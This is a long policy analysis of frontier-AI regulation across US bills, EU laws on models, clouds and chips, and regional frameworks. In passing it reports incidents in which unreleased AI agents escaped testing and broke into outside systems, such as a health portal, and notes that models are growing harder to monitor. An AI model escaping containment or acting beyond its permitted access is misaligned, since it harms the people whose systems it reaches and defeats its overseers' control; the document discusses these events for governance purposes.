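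FRONTIER's three tiers cover only companies that have trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP. The upper tiers also depend on a developer's total revenue and AI spending, but no amount of either brings in a company whose models all stay below that threshold. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal goes much further. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework under which an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's permission to operate, with reapproval every ten years. The framework does not define "AI company", so it could cover a $1 billion firm that only sells software built on someone else's model.

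Revenue is a poor test for companies that do not sell anything. A laboratory with $10 billion from investors, no customers and an internal model above 10^26 FLOP would fall into FRONTIER's lowest tier, because the higher tiers require revenue as well as spending. California's framework duty has the same gap. It would be better to select companies by their spending on AI research, with no revenue or compute condition. The regulator could then use capability tests to decide which of their models need stricter precautions, and keep compute as an early warning for companies it does not know about. This would still miss a small team that made a major advance with little money, as would any other trigger that applies before the model exists.

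### Internal models, open weights and training abroad

Release is a worse point for regulation than it was when the main danger was what customers might do with a model, because developers now use their strongest models to write code and run experiments before anyone outside has access. The MONITOR Act requires approval at release, so a developer could use a model internally without approval. The Kill Switch Act covers only systems that an operator offers to others and from which it earned at least $500 million in the previous year. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face break-in, which prompted the bill, began in such a test with an unreleased model.

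Among the current proposals, the SAFE AI Act deals with this most directly by requiring tests before internal deployment. FRONTIER's July text relies on reports of risk from internal use and on emergency orders. An order can work only if someone inside the company notices the danger and tells the government in time. That is a lot to assume, given that OpenAI took 29 days to inform a victim after its security team had recorded the Australian breach.

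Downloadable weights create the opposite problem, because nobody can recall them after release. FRONTIER treats publishing weights as a possible "substantial modification" that requires a new risk assessment, which is useful only if it happens before publication. Anyone with the weights can remove the model's safeguards with a little further training. A draft statute by the policy analyst Dean W. Ball would make anyone who fine-tunes a model or substantially changes its weights the developer of the modified version. This is fair to the original developer, but it moves the duty to someone who may be anonymous and in another country. Chinese law has a similar difficulty, because a company that only publishes a file may not be offering a "service" to the public.

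An American developer would not escape FRONTIER by training its model abroad. It covers any company "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a frontier model, wherever the training took place, and it counts affiliates' revenue and spending together. A developer that trained through a Norwegian subsidiary would therefore still have duties at home. Inspecting the site would be harder, because American officials would need Norway's consent, and US rules on rented compute would not help, since they deal with who the customer is. A company that moved its headquarters abroad would either give up much of its access to American customers or remain subject to American law. No American or Chinese rule for developers clearly applies to the Chinese-owned firm in Johor if it does no business in the United States and offers nothing to the public in China.

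### Licensing before training

None of the three bills requires a licence before a training run, although under the SAFE AI Act CAISI could impose something close to one by limiting the inputs to development. CSIS notes that OpenAI once advocated licences for powerful models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now proposes mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or deploy them internally, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a powerful new model to help build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, while Casar wants a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

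Amodei's plan is much stricter than a draft bill that Anthropic circulated weeks earlier. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft could make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. Legislators should therefore judge each of the company's proposals by its text.

The best argument for regulating models before training is that they can do harm before release, for example if a model escapes from a test or thieves steal its weights. Officials also have more influence before training, because refusing a plan is easier than telling a company to shelve a model on which it has already spent a billion dollars. So few developers can train frontier models that a regulator could examine each plan properly.

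However, there is no model to test yet, so officials would have to predict its abilities from the compute, data and training method, and Anthropic's figures show that compute alone is now a poor guide. Delays would hurt new companies more than established ones, which can keep selling their existing models while they wait. A licence also gives the government a way to punish its opponents. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a new model and denying it to the other, or approving a model from a company in which the president's family has invested. These cases are hypothetical, but the concern is reasonable because the administration has been fighting Anthropic in court over a military contract since February. Courts can correct some abuses, but a company that wins its case after a year may already have fallen behind its competitors.

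Much of this criticism applies to licensing a predicted model, but less of it applies to licensing the place where the company trains. Before training begins, inspectors can check whether the test environment is cut off from the internet, who can copy the weights, whether someone monitors the agents at night, and how quickly staff can shut down a run. Tests at fixed points during training could then determine whether the run continues. The law could make these conditions public, set a deadline for decisions and allow a quick appeal, which would leave officials less room for favouritism than the present secret framework does. The Foundation for American Innovation, which considers the July FRONTIER Act unusually promising, supports a power to suspend development. That power is useful only if the government knows about a run before it goes wrong.

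The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed the act in early 2027, government evaluators would begin routine testing in the second half of 2028.

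## The European Union's separate laws for models, clouds and chips

The European Union already has a regulator with binding powers over frontier models, the AI Office, while bills in the US Congress would create one. The office is a department of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules for these models. The NIS2 cybersecurity directive covers cloud companies, as would the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission has proposed. Chips come under an industrial-policy law and an export regulation that the member states apply. All these laws create duties, but no EU or national official is responsible for following a training run from the chips to the finished model.

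### What providers of models owe

The AI Act places its duties on the provider, the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. Providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model about its limits, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds further duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. Their providers must:

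- evaluate the model, including through tests that try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office
- protect the model and its hardware against attack

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP of compute. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model crosses that threshold or it becomes clear that the model will. The Commission describes this as a duty to give notice when providers know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so notice can arrive during training. The provider doesn't have to wait for a reply before continuing.

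The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its capabilities or its number of users, and it can move the threshold in either direction. The Act is therefore less affected than the American laws as compute becomes a less reliable measure of capability. But the Commission can designate a smaller model only if it knows the model exists.

Most large developers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to meet these duties. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and France's Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Providers that have not signed must show that they comply in some other way.

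### How market access reaches foreign developers

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to any company that offers such models in the EU, regardless of the company's nationality or where its chips are. Companies outside the EU generally have to appoint a representative there. The Act also covers companies that publish weights for free download as part of their business. Arab48 notes that open-source models can be exempt from some documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risk.

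Suppose the Chinese-owned firm in Johor rents 2,000 H100s to train a model. At 40% utilisation, the training run would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 146 days. If the firm planned to sell the model in Europe, it would have to notify the Commission, even though the chips were in Malaysia and the firm had no European office. It would then have to give the AI Office risk assessments and incident reports, while the Malaysian government would have no comparable right to information about the model.

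The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Such a fine is a serious threat to a company with many European customers. A foreign laboratory that publishes its weights and earns nothing in Europe could ignore both the fine and an order to withdraw the model.

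### Models that nobody has released

The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, also exempts a company's own model when it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, and Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use.

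The break-in at Hugging Face made this ambiguity important. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think the Act does not apply to models still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the rules during tests, but that the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

The official's position makes sense as policy but has a weak basis in the text. Placing a model on the market means supplying it to others, and a developer whose model escapes has not supplied it to anyone. The Commission has a better case if the model was already on sale. One of the two models that broke out was OpenAI's flagship, Sol, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If OpenAI was already offering Sol in the EU, the exclusion for testing before release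 would not cover it. The Commission would have a harder case on the second model, and would probably have to argue that once a provider releases a model, Article 55 also covers risks that arose during its development.

That argument would not help with a model that a company never releases. An American laboratory could use such a model in Texas to write code and run AI experiments without having any obligations to the AI Office, unless the work was essential to a service it sold in Europe. The notification duty has the same limit.

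The Act also excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. A company that sells a general-purpose model to the public keeps its duties as a provider even if a defence ministry also buys the model. But if a member state's armed forces trained a frontier model for their own use, the AI Office would have no power to examine it. The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, so it applies even if the system's failure could do great harm to civilians.

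### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on providers took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents and information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. It has wide discretion over when to use these powers, so a foreign government that is worried about a model cannot require an evaluation.

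The AI Office sent its first requests for information that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents providers and 29 August was a Saturday. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but a provider that ignores one risks a fine.

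On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their escaped agents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the Commission on their first incidents before making them public, which is more than most governments got, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes do not know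 what their own agents are doing. A duty to report is of little use in those cases, because a company cannot report an incident until somebody notices it.

Virkkunen also said the Act obliges providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. Article 55 requires evaluation but does not require outsiders to do it. The explicit commitment to use external evaluators is in the voluntary Code, which allows exceptions. The AI Office could hold signatories to that commitment, but would have more difficulty with a company that had not signed.

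The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan. That is about seven people for each of the five or so frontier laboratories, if none worked on other providers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 scientific experts also advises the office. People who work with providers can report possible violations through a secure whistleblower tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. This tool may be more useful than further questions to a company for learning about incidents it has not disclosed.

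### Protecting cloud customers from foreign control

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June as COM(2026) 502, addresses a different concern, that a foreign government could order a cloud company from outside the EU to hand over European data or cut off its service. The Commission calls the ability to avoid this "sovereignty". Three such companies control more than 70% of the European cloud market, while the share of European providers fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022.

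The proposal would sort cloud services for public bodies into four "Union assurance levels". The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the conditions for each level, which add to those of the level below.

| Level | Can a foreign-controlled company qualify? | Who assesses the service first | Main conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | The company itself | Company, equipment and customer data in the EU |
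| 2 | Yes, with safeguards | Independent auditor | Staff also in the EU; no foreign access to data or power to disrupt the service |
| 3 | Only from an approved "associated" country | Independent auditor | Staff are EU citizens |
| 4 | No | Independent auditor | No effective foreign control over the software |

Under Article 29, member states and EU institutions would have a year to identify the public activities that matter for public order, such as policing and defence, and decide which of the top three levels each one needs. They would have to do this again at least every two years. They would have to consider how sensitive the data is, whether a foreign state could gain unlawful access to it and what would happen if the service stopped. The Commission could overrule a level it considered inadequate. Public bodies that carry out these activities would then have to buy services at the required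 level, and all other public bodies would need at least level 1. These assessments would cover risks to a ministry that uses a cloud, but not the risk that another customer of the same cloud trains a dangerous model.

An associated country must meet strict conditions. For example, it may not have laws that make its cloud companies enforce sanctions or embargoes, unless EU or member-state law recognises those measures as legitimate. The United States would struggle to qualify, so Amazon, Google and Microsoft would probably be limited to the first two levels unless they gave up control of the service.

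The criteria do not cover hardware. Level 4 would protect a ministry against an American order to the cloud company, but a level 4 service could run entirely on Nvidia chips made in Taiwan, and the United States could still refuse a licence for the replacements.

### No law asks who rents the chips

The proposal does not require cloud companies to identify their customers or report large training runs. In the sovereignty rules' audit annex, "customer" means only a public body. The nearest provision, Article 15, would have the Commission monitor the EU's computing capacity, demand and shortage, but those totals would not show who was using the capacity. National authorities could inspect cloud companies' premises, but only to enforce the sovereignty rules. Recital 10 counts remote access to an AI system as a cloud service but excludes the system itself and its underlying model.

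Auditors would trace every direct and indirect shareholder of the cloud company up to its ultimate owner. The American rule on remote access, section 744.24, requires similar enquiries about the customer. Under the EU proposal, a Singapore company that wanted to sell level 2 services to a French ministry would have to disclose who owned it, but not who owned a customer renting its other 10,000 chips.

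The proposal would also make data centres easier to build. Member states would designate acceleration zones where permitting could take no more than 12 months. The conditions for these zones cover matters such as energy, water and fair access. The Commission hopes to triple EU data centre capacity within five to seven years. The EU and member states would provide computing power for "frontier AI priority projects", which need at least three member states and pooled resources. The selection criteria do not include safety precautions, although the AI Act would apply if a project put its model on the market.

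NIS2 is in force and covers cloud and data-centre companies directly. They must manage cybersecurity risks and report significant incidents to national authorities, with a first warning within 24 hours. A company based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU if it offers cloud services there. A training run that works as planned is not an incident, so companies do not have to report it under these rules. EU law, including NIS2, also does not require cloud companies to check who their customers are, even when they rent out 10,000 AI chips. NIS2 does require companies that register internet domain names to collect and verify their customers' details.

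Suppose the data centre in the running example were in Marseille instead of Johor, and the Chinese-owned firm planned to sell its model only in China. The AI Act would not apply, because nobody would offer the model in Europe. NIS2 would require the operator to secure its network, and the new cloud law would matter only if the operator wanted public contracts. No EU law covered here would require anybody to tell the French government or the AI Office about the training run. However, the firm's use of more than 12 million TPP of US-controlled chips would trigger the American licence requirement, so the US government could know more about the training run than the French government or the EU did.

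### Common chip rules, national licences

The EU's first Chips Act, from 2023, supports European chip production and gives the European Commission emergency powers in a shortage. The Commission says the proposed Chips Act 2.0 would promote investment in advanced semiconductors, strengthen supply chains and create demand. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* adds that the new act would make it easier for the EU to invest directly in cross-border chip projects. None of these aims concerns who outside the EU may obtain the chips.

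The Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 governs export licences for civilian goods with possible military uses. A company established in the EU needs a licence, normally from its own member state, to export goods on the EU's common list. A 2025 update added several kinds of chipmaking equipment and advanced computing circuits to the list. The regulation also allows controls on unlisted goods in some cases, for instance if the exporter knows they are meant for weapons of mass destruction.

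Export licensing is the clearest control responsibility in EU law. Member states must require a licence to export listed items, and the Commission could take a state to the EU's Court of Justice if it let companies export without one. But each state decides whether to grant the licence. It must first consult any member state that has recently refused an essentially identical sale, but it can then approve the sale anyway if it explains why. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to the member states, so they have been reluctant to give up these decisions.

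The Netherlands licenses exports of ASML's chipmaking machines, and its decisions affect the whole Union. It has also added its own national controls. German companies supply the mirrors and lasers for ASML's most advanced machines, but Germany has no veto over a Dutch licence. Most dual-use goods can move between member states without a licence, so the mirrors reach the Netherlands freely and leave the EU as part of a Dutch export.

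Free movement of goods inside the EU creates an opportunity for chip smugglers. A dealer could import servers through Rotterdam, sell them to a company in another member state and apply for an export licence there. If that country's licensing office was small or careless, the Dutch authorities might never hear of the sale. US re-export rules would still apply to the chips, but BIS is responsible for enforcing them.

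Remote access to chips falls largely outside EU export controls. The Dual-Use Regulation covers listed software and technology that a company sends abroad electronically, but a customer in Shenzhen who rents chips in Frankfurt may receive neither. The chips stay in Germany, so the operator does not need an export licence for them. BIS took the same view of American law until recently, and the EU has not adopted anything like section 744.24.

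The table sets out how the laws divide the work.

| Layer | Law | Who owes the duty | Trigger | Who checks | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | AI Act | Provider, wherever it is based | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU; more duties if it has systemic risk | AI Office | Models never offered in the EU |
| Clouds | NIS2 | Cloud and data-centre companies | Providing the service in the EU | National authorities | Customers' identity and training runs |
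| Clouds | Cloud and AI Development Act (proposed) | Public buyers and the companies that supply them | Public purchase of cloud services | Auditors, national authorities and the Commission | What private customers do |
| Chips | Chips Act 2.0 (proposed) | Mainly the EU and member states, as investors | Support for chip projects | Mainly the Commission | Who receives the chips |
| Chips and machines | Dual-Use Regulation | Exporters, and the states that must license them | Export of a controlled item | Member states | Rented computing power; separate national decisions |

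### Why the Commission keeps the laws separate

In its explanation of the proposed cloud law, the Commission argues that each law has its own purpose and that the new one fills a gap between them. It says that the AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights but "does not cover aspects of sovereignty", and that NIS2 focuses entirely on technical cybersecurity. The cloud proposal therefore adds rules on foreign control without repeating either law, and the Commission wants it read together with the revision of the Chips Act. Hogan Lovells' *The EU’s Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* likewise finds that the AI Act and NIS2 do not directly address exposure to foreign law.

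The EU also has separate laws because it can act only where its treaties give it power. The cloud proposal uses one power to harmonise rules for the single market and another to support industry, and the industry power does not allow the EU to harmonise national laws. Export controls belong to trade policy, and national security is reserved to the member states. A single law for models, clouds and chips would have to combine these powers, and governments would probably fight over it for years.

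These are good reasons for having several laws, but they do not explain why none of them covers large cloud customers. The EU's anti-money-laundering rules, which make banks identify their customers, rest on the same single-market power as the cloud proposal. The Commission could therefore have required cloud companies to identify anyone renting thousands of AI chips, or given the AI Office a right to information from those companies. The European Parliament and the member states are still considering the proposal and could add either measure.

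### Would the sovereignty rules block access?

The main criticism of the proposal is that it could control too much. *Build AI, Don’t Block Access*, which the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) wrote before the Commission published its text, argues that strict ownership rules would cut Europeans off from the best computing power. It cites a ranking of AI cloud companies by the research firm SemiAnalysis, in which only three EU-based companies reach the top three of the four recommended tiers. The best of them, Nebius, emerged from the break-up of the Russian company Yandex. Moving a large training job down one tier, from gold to silver, raises its total cost by about 15%. Europe could not quickly build replacements, because the supply of advanced chips and memory will stay tight through at least 2027 and large buyers have already reserved much of the capacity.

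ICLE also doubts that European ownership provides the promised protection. A Canadian authority ordered OVH, a French cloud company, to hand over data it held in Europe. Any company that does business abroad can face such orders, whoever owns it.

The published text is milder than the rule ICLE feared. It does not restrict ordinary private customers, so Mistral could still train a model on American-owned servers. American companies can qualify for the first two levels, and a public body can buy outside the system if no suitable recognised service exists or the cost would be disproportionate.

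But the critics have a point about access to the models themselves. Because the proposal counts remote access to an AI system as a cloud service, a ministry that needed level 3 could not normally buy access to Claude or GPT directly from the American developer. It would need a European host with permission to run the model, and developers of closed models may not want to give a host their weights. The restrictions could also spread to private companies in critical sectors such as energy and banking, because Article 31 would let the Commission require risk assessments and precautions from them.

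Events in Washington have strengthened the case for sovereignty. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* notes that the sudden suspension of a leading American model came nine days after the Commission announced its package. European customers lost access because of a decision their governments had no part in. Even a level 4 cloud would not have kept that model available, because the levels cover the service that delivers a model and not the model's developer. European governments can protect themselves against such a suspension only if they have another good model to use, which supports the proposal's investment in frontier AI more than its ownership rules.

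ICLE gives the end of 2027 as the target for adopting the Commission's proposal, which would apply a year after entering into force. Chips Act 2.0 has an earlier target, the second quarter of 2027.

### Checking a developer's compute figures

In an open letter that Uuk describes, three campaign groups call on the EU to build the capacity to verify what AI providers declare, including their compute use and evaluation results. The groups are The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, and they are joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories point out that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They also want the Commission to follow up its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market.

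Slightly understating the compute used to train a model can keep it below the EU threshold for presumed systemic risk. A training run on 4,000 H100s for 80 days at 40% utilisation uses about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. If the developer reported 70 days, the figure would be about 9.6 × 10^24, which is below it. The cloud company's bill would show the missing ten days, but the AI Office's power to demand information is directed at the model's provider.

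The AI Office can already ask a model's provider how much compute it used and how long training took, because the Act requires both in the technical documentation. It could also ask for the cloud contract and usage records as supporting evidence. But it would need the cloud company's cooperation or a new legal power to check any of this independently.

A reporting duty in the Cloud and AI Development Act would provide that evidence for data centres in the EU, but most frontier training takes place in the United States. The EU could instead amend the AI Act to require a provider offering a model with systemic risk in Europe to submit a signed statement from whoever supplied the computing power. The duty would apply even if the model was trained in Texas or Johor, and inspectors would not have to enter a foreign data centre. It would work less well for Google, which would be certifying its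 own figures, so the AI Office would need an outside auditor in that case. The duty would still depend on a sale in Europe, so it would not cover the firm in Marseille that sold only to China.

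## Regional frameworks outside the European Union

The European Union can pass laws that bind companies directly, while other regional organisations mostly rely on treaties that each state has to ratify or on non-binding advice. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has written a treaty on AI. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has published AI guidelines, the African Union has an AI strategy, and Latin American and Caribbean governments adopted the Santiago Declaration on AI in 2023.

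| | Binds states? | Reaches private developers? | Covers compute and cloud? | Covers chips? | Who checks? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Yes, once in force | Yes, but each state chooses how | Not expressly | No | National oversight bodies; states also report to each other |
| ASEAN guides (2024 and 2025) | No | Advice only | Not one of the nine policy areas | Not one of the nine policy areas | Nobody |
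| African Union strategy (2024) | No | Only through national laws | As something to build | No controls | Nobody with power over members |
| Santiago Declaration (2023) | No | No duties | No duties | No duties | Nobody |

### What the Council of Europe convention requires

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (Council of Europe, 2024) opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. It requires each party to make sure that activities "within the lifecycle" of AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under Article 16, this means parties must identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks. Parties must also require tests before a system's first use, but only "where appropriate", and each party decides when that is.

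The same article requires parties to consider a ban or moratorium on certain uses of AI. A government could comply by considering a ban on emotion recognition in schools, without asking whether a training run should go ahead.

The convention does not mention computing power, cloud services or chips. Its official commentary, the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), interprets "lifecycle" broadly, from a system's design to its retirement, regardless of who is involved. A government could argue that renting out 10,000 chips for a training run is part of that lifecycle and use the convention to justify customer checks, but it would not be obliged to introduce them. The report also says the convention is limited to the Council of Europe's mandate and is not intended to regulate AI technology as such.

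### Each state chooses its rules for companies

Parties must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies.

The Dutch government's record of the treaty, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Overheid.nl), reproduces three of these declarations. Norway will apply the full set of obligations to private companies, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will use its AI Act to apply the obligations to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the Union. The convention therefore adds little where the AI Act has gaps. If the Chinese-owned firm in the running example trained a model in Marseille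 and sold it only in China, it would probably fall outside both.

According to the explanatory report, "other appropriate measures" can be voluntary. If the United States ratified, it could plausibly cite the White House Accord, in which six companies promised to hire outside auditors. It could also use a clause for countries with federal systems, under which the federal government might only have to recommend the convention's rules to states such as California and Texas.

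PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, has always wanted such a treaty to cover private actors. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) argues that the lack of clarity about this coverage makes the law less predictable, a serious fault when private companies build most AI systems. The flexibility was probably necessary to get the United States and other non-European governments to sign. But it allows one party to regulate its frontier developers and another to ask them to regulate themselves, with both complying with the treaty.

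### Defence, security and research

The convention does not cover national defence. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though these activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. Opinio Juris calls this a blanket exemption, but it quotes the article as covering "national interests", which would be much wider than the final text. According to the explanatory report, the convention still covers the civilian uses of a system that also has security uses. But a government could describe a national laboratory's training run as a security activity, and no outside body could overrule it.

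Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption is better drafted than the corresponding exclusion in the AI Act. A government would have struggled to rely on it for the internal OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian health portal in June 2026. The agent apparently saw no patient records, but letting an unreleased agent reach such a system clearly could interfere with privacy.

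Even where the research exemption applies, Article 25 requires parties to exchange information, "as appropriate", about risks that arise in research and in the private sector. This comes close to a duty to warn other governments about a dangerous unreleased model. The provision would not have helped Australia, which took part in the negotiations but has not signed. A government also cannot warn others about risks that its own companies have not disclosed to it.

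### Reports but no inspectors

Each party must appoint one or more independent bodies to oversee its compliance and give them enough powers, expertise and resources. Each party must also report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose fines. If Norway thought Britain was neglecting its duties over Google DeepMind, it could raise the matter at the Conference and negotiate with Britain.

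The convention does not yet bind anyone. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The signatories are 15 Council of Europe member states, the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

Only two of the 21 appear to have ratified. The EU did so on 15 May 2026, and the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) records that Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October. The Council of Europe's November list showed no others as of late that month. Because the EU is not a Council of Europe member state, at least two of the three ratifications still needed must come from member states. The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which starts with the last of these. If that one arrived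 in mid-December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

Of the states in the running example, only the United States and the Netherlands (through the EU) have any link to the convention. Malaysia, Singapore and China did not take part in the negotiations, so they can join only after it enters into force, and only if all existing parties agree to invite them.

### ASEAN's voluntary guides

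ASEAN's first text, the Guide on AI Governance and Ethics of February 2024, sets out common principles and recommends good practice (law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, *Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*). Its seven principles include transparency, fairness, security and human accountability. In January 2025, ASEAN added a supplement on generative AI, this time for policymakers (ASEAN, 2025). Members adopt its recommendations voluntarily (Juwita, 2025, *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks*).

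The supplement covers nine policy areas, including incident reporting, testing, security and safety research. A framework that Singapore published in May 2024 covers the same nine. Singapore also chairs ASEAN's working group on AI through its agency IMDA, according to IMDA's page *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance*. In January 2025 ministers widened the group's mandate to include leading regional discussions on safety, standards and regulation. The group can advise and coordinate, but it has no power to license a data centre or demand a customer list.

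The supplement treats frontier risks as a matter for the future, because the most advanced models "are not widespread in ASEAN at this time". That is fair as a description of models made in the region. One of its case studies is PhoGPT, a Vietnamese model with 3.7 billion parameters, or weights. Its developer trained it on about 100 billion tokens, or fragments of text. The usual estimate of training compute allows six operations per parameter for each token:

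6 × (3.7 × 10^9) × (1.0 × 10^11) ≈ 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP

This is less than a thousandth of the EU's threshold of 10^25. But the remark is misleading about the role of ASEAN's members as host states. Five months after the supplement came out, the Malaysian government was answering questions about a Chinese company that had reportedly used Nvidia chips in Malaysia to train a language model. The region's exposure to frontier risk depends on the chips in its data centres as well as the models its own companies build.

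ASEAN has no common export-control list, so Malaysia and Singapore each apply their own law. In October 2025, ASEAN negotiators announced that they had substantially concluded the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, a binding agreement on digital trade that covers areas such as electronic payments, data flows and cooperation on emerging technology. The topics they announced did not include chip exports or checks on who rents computing power.

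### Africa and Latin America

The African Union's Executive Council endorsed the Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. The strategy encourages governments to write national AI policies, train people and attract investment, but it is not binding. It treats compute mainly as something Africa lacks, and calls for more data centres and high-performance computing but does not propose that members license or monitor them. These priorities are sensible for most African governments because they have no large AI data centres to supervise.

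The African Union can also make binding treaties, though slowly. It adopted its convention on cybersecurity and personal data in 2014, and the convention came into force in 2023, after the fifteenth ratification. At that pace, a treaty on compute adopted in 2027 would take effect in 2036.

The Santiago Declaration supports ethical AI and regional cooperation, and draws on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. It creates no legal duties for states or developers.

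### Why the frameworks stop at the use of AI

The mandates of these organisations explain much of the pattern. The Council of Europe exists to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its founding statute excludes national defence. Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that this setting affected how the treaty covers public authorities and private actors. Negotiators at a human-rights body had little reason to discuss chip shipments, which do not violate anyone's privacy. ASEAN's guides grew out of work on ethics and digital trade, and the African strategy grew out of development policy.

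A lack of industry is a good explanation for Africa and much of Latin America, but it doesn't fit the other two cases. The United States, Japan and the EU, which together control most of the world's chip design and chipmaking equipment, took part in the Council of Europe's negotiations. Malaysia packages and tests chips on a large scale and hosts some of Asia's biggest data centres.

Governments are reluctant to share control over export licensing because a decision can reveal intelligence about a buyer and offend a trading partner. Even the EU, which has its own court and a common list of controlled goods, leaves each licence to a member state. ASEAN takes decisions by consensus and has no comparable court, so its members are very unlikely to share more control than EU states do.

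### Is a region the right level?

The AI supply chain does not follow regional borders. ASEAN includes Malaysia and Singapore but none of the other states in the running example. If ASEAN required a licence for every large training run, the Chinese-owned firm could rent chips in India or the Gulf instead, and ASEAN's members would lose the investment without making anyone safer. The records that would help them most, such as chip serial numbers and sales lists, are in the United States. If several regions set different thresholds, developers could also choose which region's rules to work under.

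The European Parliament seems to accept part of this argument. It voted 405 to 133 for a resolution calling for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. But nuclear controls are a poor argument against regional bodies, because Euratom in Europe and a joint agency of Brazil and Argentina both inspect nuclear material alongside UN inspectors.

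Small states have a different reason to act together, because they bargain badly alone. Four of the five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026 belong to ASEAN, but so far each has responded on its own. Together the four could offer BIS common customer checks and a shared register of large clusters, and ask in return for serial numbers, sales records and faster licences for their own cloud companies. Common rules would also stop a tenant from avoiding questions about its owners by moving from Johor to Thailand.

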